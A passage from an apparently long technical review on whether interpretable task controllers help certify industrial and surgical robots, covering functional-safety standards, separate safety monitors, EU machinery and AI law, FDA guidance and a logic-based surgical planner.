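With editable concepts, people corrected 60% of the model's errors on birds but changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones. The model alone was right 80% of the time, so they raised its accuracy by about 3 percentage points (0.12 − 0.088). If the model had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have lowered its accuracy by about 7 points. To break even at that accuracy, they would have to change no more than about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones.

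People would probably overrule a more reliable model less often. The formula also counts every mistake equally, but a robot that stops needlessly may lose a few seconds, while one that fails to stop when it should may injure someone. Frequent overruling can therefore be sensible even if it lowers the share of correct decisions. With more than two possible actions, an operator who rejects the robot's choice still has to work out which action is right.

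People's opinions are a poor guide to whether they rely on a system appropriately. In the email study, help from the model raised accuracy by 5 to 7 points, but participants were no more confident in their answers. Overall trust in the model didn't differ significantly between the three kinds of help in either study. But people who edited concepts agreed slightly less strongly that the model could outperform a novice than people who saw only its answers. Seeing the model's mistakes may have made them more sceptical, which seems appropriate for a model that was wrong a fifth of the time.

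Experience doesn't always correct a misunderstanding of how a system works. *Fact Sheet Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), from the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a six-month study of drivers using driver assistance systems. Drivers who knew a lot about the system improved their understanding. Those who knew little didn't, and some of them, including some in a highly confident group, understood it less well at the end. Drivers' scores for understanding also didn't predict how they responded to unusual situations in a simulator. This result doesn't support the assumption that people who understand a system will intervene well, but it doesn't show that understanding is useless either, because AAA thinks the small sample probably explains it.

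None of these experiments tested traces with safety certifiers or surgeons at work. Bogani and colleagues mention a study by Furby and colleagues (2025) in which people with dermatology expertise used a concept model to classify images. That study had no comparison group that worked without help or saw only the model's answer, so it can't show what the concepts contributed.

A certifier's job also differs from the tasks in these studies. Certifiers can take their time examining a printed tree for paths that should not exist. A surgeon supervising a robot is closer to the safety driver, with a patient to watch and little time to read. A display that helps the certifier could easily be useless to the surgeon, and vice versa.

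## Safety certification of industrial robots

A certifier reads a robot's decision tree to check whether the robot could hurt someone. Errors such as placing a part on the wrong tray are mostly the owner's concern. Engineers developed methods for judging safety long before robots learned from data, and those methods generally assume that people wrote the software from a specification.

### How functional safety works

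The work starts with a list of hazards, or potential sources of harm. The bin robot's arm could hit someone who has walked into its cell, for example, or its gripper could crush a finger. Engineers estimate the risk of each hazard by combining the probability of harm with its severity, then reduce that risk until it is tolerable. IEC 61508, the basic international standard in this field, ranks the ways of reducing risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of the international report TR 5469, gives the order as inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. An arm too light and slow to injure anyone is therefore better than a fast arm with a scanner, which is better than a fast arm with only a warning sign.

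Functional safety deals with protective devices that depend on electronics and software working correctly. Each device carries out a safety function, which brings the machine to a safe state or keeps it there when a specific dangerous event occurs. One safety function for the bin robot would be to stop the arm before a person who enters the cell can reach it. The robot's normal task of moving parts to the tray is not a safety function.

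Engineers then decide how reliable each safety function has to be. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For machinery, *AI at work* (2021) singles out two more specific standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, and the latter defines five performance levels (PLs). When a function is in frequent or continuous use, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous hardware failures:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
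|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | none | PL a |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1 | PL b or c |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | SIL 3 | PL e |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | none |

These rates suit hardware that fails at random, such as a relay whose contacts weld together. A software fault is present from the start and causes the same failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise, which is called a systematic failure. A missing branch in a behaviour tree has no published failure rate, so IEC 61508 prescribes software development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises.

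Requirements traceability, one of these methods, links requirements and tests in both directions, so an assessor can start from either.

Verification checks each stage of development against the one before, and validation checks the finished machine against its safety requirements. Someone independent also assesses the work. At the lowest safety integrity levels, this can be a colleague who wasn't involved in the project, but at the highest, IEC 61508 calls for a separate organisation.

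### What ISO 10218 made explicit in 2025

ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the cell around the robot. Both replace editions from 2011 and apply to workplaces where the public is excluded and the people near the robot are working adults.

According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the revision makes functional safety requirements "more explicit rather than implied". Part 1 now has a binding annex on safety functions and divides robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements. Class I robots undergo a test of the maximum force their arms can exert. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates most of an earlier document on robots that work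 close to people.

Part 1 has separate headings for the emergency stop, the protective stop, speed limit monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. A safety device triggers a protective stop when, for example, someone enters the cell. Part 1 has no heading for machine learning or for how the robot chooses its next task.

The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. The same arm may be harmless holding a sponge and dangerous holding a knife. An assessor therefore has to know what the robot will do, and a readable task controller might help to show this.

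### The argument for traceable control

People who expect readable controllers to be easier to certify usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. An assessor has to see evidence that any behaviour that can cause harm meets its requirements under foreseeable conditions.
2. Engineers can check explicit rules against those requirements one by one.
3. Engineers can't yet check large neural networks this way.
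4. Traceable controllers are therefore easier to certify.

TR 5469 offers considerable support for this. In ordinary safety software, engineers map each hazard to one or more countermeasures, which they usually design to be tested separately and not interfere with each other. In a machine-learning system, training data largely replace the written specification, so engineers have no individual statements to trace and can't be sure how a particular group of examples affected the finished network.

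Suppose the bin robot sometimes reaches for a part while a hand is in the bin. In a behaviour tree, an engineer can add the condition "no hand in bin" before the picking skill, then check that every route to that skill passes through it. For a learned picking policy, the team might add 1,000 recordings to the training data in which the arm waits for a hand to leave. The new policy may wait more reliably, but it may also no longer handle some other hazard, so the team has to test everything again.

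This advantage also applies to every software update. IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of what each change affects and re-verification of the affected modules. An engineer can compare the old and new versions of a decision tree and see which branches differ. Retraining a neural network can change every parameter, so comparing the parameters reveals almost nothing about which behaviour has changed.

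All of this assumes that the task controller is responsible for keeping people safe. In most industrial cells, it isn't.

### A safe cell with an opaque picking policy

Suppose a factory replaces the bin robot's behaviour tree with a neural network that turns camera images directly into arm movements. The cell has a laser scanner near the floor and a safety controller, a small computer with fixed software that can cut power to the arm's motors. The scanner, the safety controller and the power switches are safety-rated, and none of them takes commands from the network.

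When someone steps into the protected zone, the scanner's output changes and the safety controller triggers a protective stop, regardless of the policy's motion commands. After the person leaves, the arm stays still until someone outside the cell presses a reset button.

The engineers have to make the protected zone large enough. A simplified form of the usual calculation is

S = K × T + C

where S is how far the zone must extend beyond the arm's reach, K is the person's walking speed, T is the total time the system needs to stop the arm, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the scanner detects them. Machine safety standards commonly use 1.6 m/s for K. Suppose the scanner takes 0.1 seconds to react, the safety controller 0.05 and the arm 0.45, and C is 1.2 m because the scanner detects legs rather than outstretched hands. Then

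S = 1.6 × 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.16 m

The policy affects this calculation only through the arm's stopping time, which depends on the arm's speed and load. If the policy moved the arm so fast that it took 0.8 seconds to stop, the zone would need to be 2.72 m deep. The safety controller therefore monitors the arm's speed and stops the arm if it reaches a fixed limit, and the engineers measure the stopping time at that speed with the heaviest part.

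An assessor can approve this arrangement without reading the policy's parameters. The evidence consists of the scanner's certificate, the wiring, the timing measurements, the safety controller's short program and tests in which someone walks into the zone. Replacing the network with a decision tree would still require the same scanner and would leave nearly all of that evidence unchanged.

The same pattern appears outside robotics. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that shows plant operators where leaking gas is likely to spread. An independent emergency shutdown system carries out the safety function using conventional safety logic.

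*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar approach for cars, pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a simpler runtime monitor generated automatically from a formal specification. Documented links connect each safety goal to the specification, and then to the monitor's verdicts and logs, so requirements remain traceable even though the AI component has no readable decision trace.

The argument's first premise still holds in such a cell, but the harmful behaviour the assessor cares about is the arm moving while a person is within reach. The safety controller prevents that, so it is the part that must meet the requirement.

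### When a separate safety controller isn't enough

This arrangement works when a simple sensor can detect the danger and stopping removes it. Neither is guaranteed.

A scanner can't detect that the gripper has picked up a leaking battery and is about to put it in a box of cardboard. A force limit that protects people from a bare gripper doesn't protect them from a blade held in that gripper. In these cases, the danger depends on what the object is and what the robot is about to do with it, so the monitor would need much of the same knowledge as the task controller. It might need its own neural network to recognise the battery, and the assessor would then face the original problem again in the monitor.

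Stopping can also be dangerous. An arm holding a heavy panel over a worker may still be dangerous after it stops, and a two-legged robot may fall over if its motors lose power. The system then needs a reliable backup controller that can put the panel down or keep the robot standing. TR 5469 adds that the monitor must switch early enough for the machine to reach the safe state despite its momentum.

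Monitors can also be too restrictive. If an arm with a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² has to work as close as 2 cm to a fixture, a fixed speed limit would have to be

√(2 × 4 × 0.02) = 0.4 m/s

everywhere in the cell. The learned policy would then add little, because the limit would dictate most of the robot's behaviour. A better monitor uses the distance d to the fixture and the speed v towards it, and allows any combination for which

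d − v² / 2a ≥ 0

where a is the deceleration. At half a metre from the fixture, the arm may now move at 2 m/s. The monitor starts braking when the left side reaches zero, allowing a little extra for its own reaction time. Control engineers call such a formula a barrier function. It lets the policy use more of the space, but a heavier part could lower the deceleration and make the formula wrong.

The policy's quality also affects safety even when the policy has no safety function, because even a good monitor will miss more violations if the policy commits more of them. Suppose a speed monitor misses one violation in 10,000. If the policy exceeds the limit once a month, a miss should occur about once every 830 years. If it exceeds the limit ten times a day, the interval between misses falls to less than three years.

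The monitor also has to be independent in practice. If it shares a camera with the policy, a dirty lens can leave both without a usable image. A crash or overload on a shared computer may stop both, unless the engineers can show that the two programs are properly separated.

A person can serve as the backup, but TR 5469 points out that this sometimes introduces new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road can't understand why the automated car is driving so carefully, and takes over. This is one of the better arguments for readable decisions in a safety system, because a display explaining why the car was driving carefully might have kept the driver from taking over. People would still have to notice the explanation in time.

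### Rules are only as safe as their inputs

Explicit rules can help when the task controller itself has to prevent harm. An engineer can check every path of a decision tree, as with the mobile robot that kept creeping towards an obstacle, or use a model checker to search a behaviour tree for violations.

But this kind of check treats the predicates as true, so it offers no protection if a detector reports an occupied cell as empty.

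Being able to read the tree therefore helps with certification less than it first seemed to. If "cell empty?" comes from a safety-rated scanner, the scanner can stop the arm directly, and the tree adds little protection. If it comes from a neural network that interprets camera images, the hard part is assessing the network.

Some hazards depend on several facts that simple sensors can measure reliably. For example, a robot that lifts car doors should release one only if both clamps on the car are closed, the load sensor shows that the frame is carrying the weight, and nobody is underneath. A short rule with four safety-rated inputs can enforce this, which a scanner alone can't, and an assessor can check all 16 combinations of inputs. Factories have long used such interlocks. An opaque policy could still choose the movements, as long as the gripper can open only when the rule's conditions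 are met.

Concept bottlenecks have a more basic weakness as safety evidence. TR 5469 notes that understanding the middle layers of a deep network isn't enough to justify its behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. An assessor would therefore need another kind of evidence for the image network that produces ConceptTree's named values.

TR 5469 describes decision trees as traditionally explainable models that quickly become too complex to understand in real applications. It mentions methods for producing smaller trees that experts can review. A program can still check a large tree for specific violations, but a reviewer may no longer notice that a requirement is missing.

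### Other evidence for neural networks

Checking a large neural network rule by rule is still largely impossible, but this doesn't rule out certifying one.

Programs can verify some small networks exhaustively, such as the drone controller whose 10,000 possible inputs fit in a table. They can also sometimes prove that changes within a given range won't alter a network's output. TR 5469 describes formal verification as possible to some extent, but hardly feasible for a complete AI system. Proofs are hard to scale up, and they also require someone to write down what the network should do. It is hard to define "detect every pedestrian" in a way that covers people in wheelchairs and everyone else who might be on the road.

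Requirements for detecting people can sometimes be written without describing how a person looks. TR 5469 cites existing standards that break person detection into measurable functions, such as returning a value within a specified tolerance for a certain number of pixels or measurement samples. Engineers can trace and test such a requirement whether or not the device uses a neural network.

Statistical evidence is another option. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number of failure-free hours needed to show that the rate is below r is

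t = −ln(1 − c) / r

where c is the desired confidence. For one dangerous failure in a million hours and 95% confidence, t is about 3 million hours. One robot would need 342 years. A fleet of 100 could do it in about three and a half years of continuous work, provided that nothing went wrong. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Any retraining could also make the earlier hours irrelevant.

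The one-in-a-million figure comes from the hardware table, and safety engineers don't normally apply it to software faults. It still indicates roughly how much testing is needed to replace a design argument with statistics alone.

Testing individual detections requires less time. To show with 95% confidence that a network misses a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 independent cases without a miss. But frames from the same video aren't independent, and the cases also have to resemble conditions in the factory where the robot will work. If no one in the test set wears dark overalls, a perfect score doesn't show that the network can detect people who do. TR 5469 suggests including more of the rare events that could cause serious harm, so that their share of the tests reflects their risk rather than their frequency.

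Simulation can supply many more test cases, including ones too dangerous to stage. Engineers then have to show that the simulator is accurate enough, usually by comparing it with physical tests. This is a lot of work, but none of it requires the controller to be readable.

### How TR 5469 classifies AI in safety systems

Older standards gave assessors little guidance. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. That interpretation is probably too broad. The relevant entry is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it seems to concern AI that corrects faults in a running system. According to TR 5469, this entry is under review.

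ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. As a technical report, it gives guidance and contains no binding requirements. It classifies AI by its role in a system and by how well engineers can justify the technology. The roles, called usage levels, are listed below with examples from the picking cell.

| Level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A network that detects people and triggers the protective stop |
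| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automated decisions | A network that diagnoses a dirty scanner |
| B1 | Used only in development, to produce a function that can make automated decisions | A program that writes the stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A program that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A picking policy that often triggers the speed monitor |
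| D | Outside the safety function and sufficiently separated to have no effect on it | A picking policy that cannot affect the safety system at all |

Levels C and D are harder to tell apart in practice than in the table. The hydrogen system's designers chose level D, for instance, but operators may rely on its forecasts when deciding whether to intervene. TR 5469 allows either level for systems that support a human supervisor.

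The scheme also has three technology classes, which are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, such as the statistical tests described above. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

At level D, existing safety concepts are enough for all three classes, because the AI can't affect the safety function. This is the formal basis for allowing an opaque policy in the picking cell. At the other levels, a Class III technology has no recognised route to approval.

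TR 5469 doesn't assign a class to every type of algorithm, so trees and rules have to be classified by its criteria. If engineers set a model's parameters by hand, they can follow the existing standards, which puts hand-written rules in Class I. A learned model can also count as Class I if people have analysed and verified it. The mobile robot's repaired tree, with four leaves and two measured inputs, would be a good candidate. A tree with thousands of leaves probably wouldn't qualify unless a program could check everything the requirements cover.

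Deep learning models are more likely to be in Class II or III. Different parts of one system can be in different classes, so ConceptTree might have a Class I tree behind a Class II image network. The network would still need the extra work, even with the tree in a lower class.

Interpretability is valuable for certification because, if people can fully explain a learned model's behaviour, engineers can in theory treat it as Class I and use the standards they already know. TR 5469 also mentions extracting knowledge from a trained model and rewriting it as ordinary software. VIPER automates something similar, provided that the extracted tree then controls the robot.

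ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, it applies to all types of AI technology unless otherwise stated, with specific detail on machine learning. Engineers are to use the requirements part together with the relevant functional safety standards, according to its German project listing, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*.

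TS 22440 was not yet a usable basis for certification in 2026. The project for Part 1 dates from May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, and ISO and IEC don't appear to have published any of the parts since. Until they do, TR 5469 is the main international guidance, and an assessor who accepts a Class II network has to rely heavily on judgement.

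### European machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. A safety component can be a physical device or software.

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. Annex I of the Regulation lists exceptions, and those in Part A require third-party assessment. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the third party has to assess only those systems. A learned picking policy with no safety function therefore falls into neither category, however opaque it is.

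The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory, but it is less clear whether it covers most neural networks, which stop learning before they go on sale.

*Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025), from the testing and certification company Intertek, argues that such frozen models are covered too. Intertek takes the term to mean what a system can do rather than when it learns. In its view, the unpredictability that concerns regulators comes from machine learning itself and so remains after training ends.

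The Regulation gives this reading some support. One reason for putting a category in Part A is uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and a frozen network can be almost as hard to assess as one that is still learning. But "self-evolving" is a strange description of a model that never changes. Intertek refers to "expert interpretations" without naming the experts, and it would gain business if more products needed third-party assessment.

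Intertek's reading covers any system with learned behaviour, so a four-leaf decision tree trained on data would need third-party assessment if it performed a safety function. An identical tree written by an engineer wouldn't need it under this entry, even though an assessor could check either tree in the same few minutes. The narrower reading would exclude both trees, but it would also exclude a frozen network with a billion parameters.

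A manufacturer can avoid the dispute by keeping machine learning out of its safety functions, as in the picking cell. If it can't, relying on the narrower reading without official confirmation would be a considerable legal risk.

### AI requirements still to come

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, could also have applied to a robot with AI in a safety function. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

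The requirements are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by a law. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

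EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise these obligations rather than remove them, but that much depends on the content of the delegated acts. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use suitable ones developed for the AI Act to show that they comply. The Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements apply in the meantime. For manufacturers that have no standard to follow, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing shortly before the change became law, advise basing risk assessments on current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

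### Does any of this require an interpretable controller?

None of these standards or laws requires a robot's task controller to be interpretable by design, but they contain several weaker obligations that a readable controller could help meet.

IEC 61508 lists simplicity and understandability among the desirable properties of safety software. TR 5469 includes transparency and explainability in the general evaluation of an AI system, but states that requiring a sufficient explanation from every Class II system is currently impractical.

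The Machinery Regulation also requires machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with some autonomy to have control systems that can record data on safety-related decision-making. The data must be kept for a year so that authorities can check compliance. A decision tree's trace would be an obvious way to provide this data. A log of a network's inputs, outputs and software version might also be enough, since the regulation requires data about the decision-making process rather than an explanation of it.

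Authorities can also ask for the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". The source code of a hand-written rule shows an inspector how the controller makes decisions, but a neural network's code can be clear while its parameters remain unreadable.

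The Regulation comes closest to requiring explanations in its section on ergonomics. Where relevant, a machine of this kind must communicate its planned actions to operators comprehensibly, for instance "what it is going to do and why". The delegated acts may add to this requirement, because the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

Both provisions concern what people can understand from the machine's messages, and neither clearly requires the stated reason to be the real one. A robot could display "I am waiting because someone is near the bin" when the network had actually stopped because of a shadow. An assessor who read "why" literally would ask for evidence that the message matches the cause. A decision tree can provide that evidence for its own branches, but a VLA's manufacturer would need intervention experiments like those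 on DeepThinkVLA.

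## Safety certification of medical robots

In the factory cell, the picking policy could stay opaque because a scanner detects anyone near the arm and stopping the arm removes the danger. A surgical robot works inside the patient throughout the operation and has to touch and cut them, so a device that stopped it whenever it came close to someone would be useless.

### When stopping harms the patient

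ZME Science explains that to remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to identify the cystic duct and the artery, clip both in specific places and cut between the clips. The operation takes longer if a robot stops before placing the first clip, but if it stops after cutting an artery whose clip has slipped, the patient bleeds until someone else closes the vessel.

The right reaction to a fault depends on the stage of the operation. Before placing the first clip, the robot might withdraw its instruments, but if a clip is half closed, it might do better to finish closing it. In *Design for Interpretability*, a position paper from the University of Verona, Fiazza and Fiorini (2021) want certifiers to verify that people can know in advance which default behaviour the robot will switch to in any error condition. An ordinary protective stop always triggers the same behaviour. Choosing between several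 behaviours requires knowing which step the robot has reached, and that information is in the task controller.

The robot can also do harm while moving normally. It could clip the wrong tube smoothly, at a permitted speed and with normal force, and a monitor that measures speed and force would miss the error. One video from *SRT-H* (2025), an experimental system for gallbladder surgery, shows the clip applier mistakenly targeting both tubes until the system corrects itself and clips only one. As with the leaking battery in the factory, a separate monitor could catch this error only if it could recognise the objects involved, here the two tubes.

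The safety case for this operation therefore can't rely on a separate protective stop alone, but such a stop can do much more in other operations. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes TSolution One, which mills bone according to a patient-specific plan while the surgeon watches. Bone is rigid, so a simple monitor could stop the cutter at the planned boundary. After a stop, the surgeon could probably finish the milling by hand. The monitor wouldn't detect a bad plan, but the surgeon has time to check the plan before cutting starts.

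### How much cleared robots decide for themselves

Lee and colleagues searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for surgical robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They found 49 and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions of levels 4 and 5 below follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
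| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs complete procedures with minimal human intervention | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 |

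Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone, one takes prostate biopsies and one harvests hair follicles. The da Vinci, a widely used robot that a surgeon steers from a console, is at level 1. The count ends in December 2023, but *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026) still describes current surgical systems as relying heavily on continuous remote control by experienced surgeons.

An autonomy level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it comes from. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, one level above Lee and colleagues' rating for the same kind of machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, meaning no autonomy, but the five-level scale has no level 0.

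According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the international technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 describes autonomy through four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. These four functions are more useful than a single autonomy number for judging what a decision trace would contribute. TSolution One generates a plan and executes it, but the surgeon approves it first, so there is a named person to ask why the robot cut where it did. A trace becomes much more important when the robot also selects the plan.

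US clearance has relied on the surgeon's oversight. Lee and colleagues write that robots at autonomy levels 2 and 3 limit the risk by having the surgeon review and choose the automated actions. The FDA treated all 49 robots as moderate-risk devices, and 44 of them reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale. Only 19 had clinical data, including all three at level 3. Lee and colleagues doubt that leaving the final decision to the surgeon will be enough for more autonomous robots, which may have to go through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest procedure.

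### What the standards require

Manufacturers of surgical robots work mainly with three international standards, and none of them requires an interpretable model.

IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from planning and requirements to testing and maintenance. The manufacturer assigns software to class A if a failure can't injure anyone, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. Software that decides where to cut would normally be in class C, which has the strictest requirements. The manufacturer has to link software requirements to tests, and each hazardous situation to the software that could cause it, the measure that controls the risk, and the evidence that the measure works.

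As with the bread robot's door requirement, these links can point only to test results, because a neural policy has no identifiable part for them to point to. IEC 62304 doesn't forbid this.

Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer assesses and reduces risks much as for an industrial robot, and keeps collecting information after the product goes on sale. If a remaining risk is too high and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefit outweighs it. This differs from the factory, where workers exposed to the risk get no such benefit. An opaque surgical robot could therefore be easier to justify than an interpretable one if clinical evidence showed that it led to fewer complications.

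IEC 80601-2-77 covers the "basic safety and essential performance" of robotically assisted surgical equipment. In medical equipment standards, essential performance means clinical functions whose loss or degradation would create an unacceptable risk, so a robot that stops when it fails isn't automatically safe. Fiazza and Fiorini consider the standard too narrow for autonomous robots because it focuses on mechanical and operational safety. They argue that a robot at level 4 is in effect practising medicine, so its certification should also cover its medical decisions.

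### FDA guidance on AI

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), its main document on the subject, is still a draft and makes non-binding recommendations about what manufacturers should submit. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, these submissions include device descriptions, performance validation, risk management plans and clear labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits. The draft also includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model for its users, and an appendix on usability testing. Manufacturers could provide all of this for an opaque network, because transparency here mostly means telling users about the device, which doesn't require them to follow its calculations.

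A second document, the FDA's final guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe future changes to an AI model, along with the tests each new version must pass, so that those changes don't each need a new submission. This makes retraining easier to manage, but again through test results rather than readable decisions.

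The FDA wants to finalise the 2025 draft guidance within its 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also published draft guidance on submissions for surgical robots in late September 2026 and intends to finalise it quickly.

In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's framework assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. A robot that chose its own surgical steps would rank high on both, whether or not its controller was interpretable.

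Readable reasoning makes a legal difference for software that advises doctors. Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* explains that such software can fall outside device regulation if it meets four conditions, one of which is that clinicians can independently review the basis of each recommendation. Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* adds that the FDA focuses on whether the clinician can understand that basis, whatever technique the software uses. A surgical robot can't use this exemption, because exempt software must not analyse medical images and may only support a clinician's judgement.

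### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

Medical devices remained directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements after the 2026 amendment that removed machinery from their direct reach. According to Arnold & Porter's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements through implementing acts where the EU's medical device regulations already contain similar ones. The law firm expects manufacturers to remain subject to both sets of rules, with the AI Act's obligations for AI safety components in such products starting on 2 August 2028.

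The Commission had proposed a different solution in December 2025, in a separate revision of the medical device regulations. The revision would add AI requirements to those regulations and make them the main law for medical devices with AI. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association, complains in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the May agreement on the AI Act left out medical devices despite this proposal.

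The proposal was still undecided in May 2026, and the amendment didn't enact it. The final act's title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the AI Act, an aviation regulation and the Machinery Regulation as the laws to be amended, but no medical device regulation. As the law stands after the amendment, the AI Act's requirement that users can interpret a high-risk system's output will apply directly to many surgical robots with AI. This requirement is weaker than requiring a controller to be interpretable by design.

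### Safety by construction

Fiazza and Fiorini would go much further than any regulator. They propose "safety by construction", in which developers design the robot for certification from the start instead of adding safeguards to a finished system. They would exclude black-box methods from anything the user depends on, though developers could still use them as temporary aids while building the robot.

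Fiazza and Fiorini argue that regulators accept a doctor's decision by default but require proof that a machine's decision is safe, which gives developers an incentive to leave decisions formally to the doctor. Often the doctor has no better information than the machine and can't meaningfully check its output. An operation can also last for hours, and people can't watch a machine attentively for that long if they have nothing to do. Fiazza and Fiorini therefore want the robot to monitor itself and alert the surgeon at specific moments, with the information needed to check the situation independently.

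They also separate safety from responsibility. The boundary between surgeon and robot becomes a kind of contract that specifies what each may assume and what each guarantees. For example, a surgeon might confirm which tube is the cystic duct, and the robot might be guaranteed to cut only between two clips on that tube. If the robot cuts elsewhere, its developers and the officials who certified it are responsible. The surgeon should step in when the robot breaks the contract, but shouldn't have to second-guess decisions the contract assigns to the robot.

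This division of responsibility doesn't need as much interpretability as Fiazza and Fiorini suggest. A log of which tube the surgeon confirmed and where the robot cut would show who broke the contract, even if a neural network controlled the cut. Interpretability then helps explain why the robot cut there. Fiazza and Fiorini argue that developers who don't know an error's cause can only compensate for some of its effects. That is a good reason to prefer interpretable controllers, but it doesn't show that opaque ones can't be safe.

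The proposal is not supported by experiments, and its scope is unclear. Interpretability "at all levels of the system" seems to exclude the neural networks that interpret endoscope images. But Fiazza and Fiorini also want independent, model-based checks on conclusions the robot reaches with data-driven methods, so they apparently expect some learned components to remain.

### A logic-based planner for a surgical training task

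Fiorini had already helped build a controller of this kind. Ginesi, Meli and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery*, used a research version of the da Vinci for the peg-and-ring task, an exercise in which trainee surgeons place rings on pegs of the same colour. In their version, which is harder than usual, some rings start on the wrong peg, some pegs are occupied, and an arm that can't reach the right peg has to pass its ring to the other arm.

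The planner uses answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming in which the engineer states facts, rules and constraints, and a solver looks for a set of conclusions that satisfies them all. As in PDDL, each action has preconditions and effects. A constraint describes something that must never happen. In simplified notation, one of them is

```
:- grasp(Arm, ring, Color), closed_gripper(Arm).
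```

which means that an arm must not grasp a ring while its gripper is closed. Two more constraints forbid moving a ring that is still on a peg before extracting it and placing a ring on an occupied peg. Ginesi and colleagues compare such constraints to safety requirements in real surgery.

The solver first looks for a plan with one time step, then two, and so on, until it finds one that achieves the goal. The plan is therefore as short as the rules allow. In one test, the red ring started on a grey peg, and arm 1 could reach both the ring and the red peg. The rules give this sequence:

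| Action of arm 1 | What has to be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move to red ring | Ring is within reach | Arm is at the ring |
| Grasp | Arm is at the ring, gripper is open | Ring is in the gripper |
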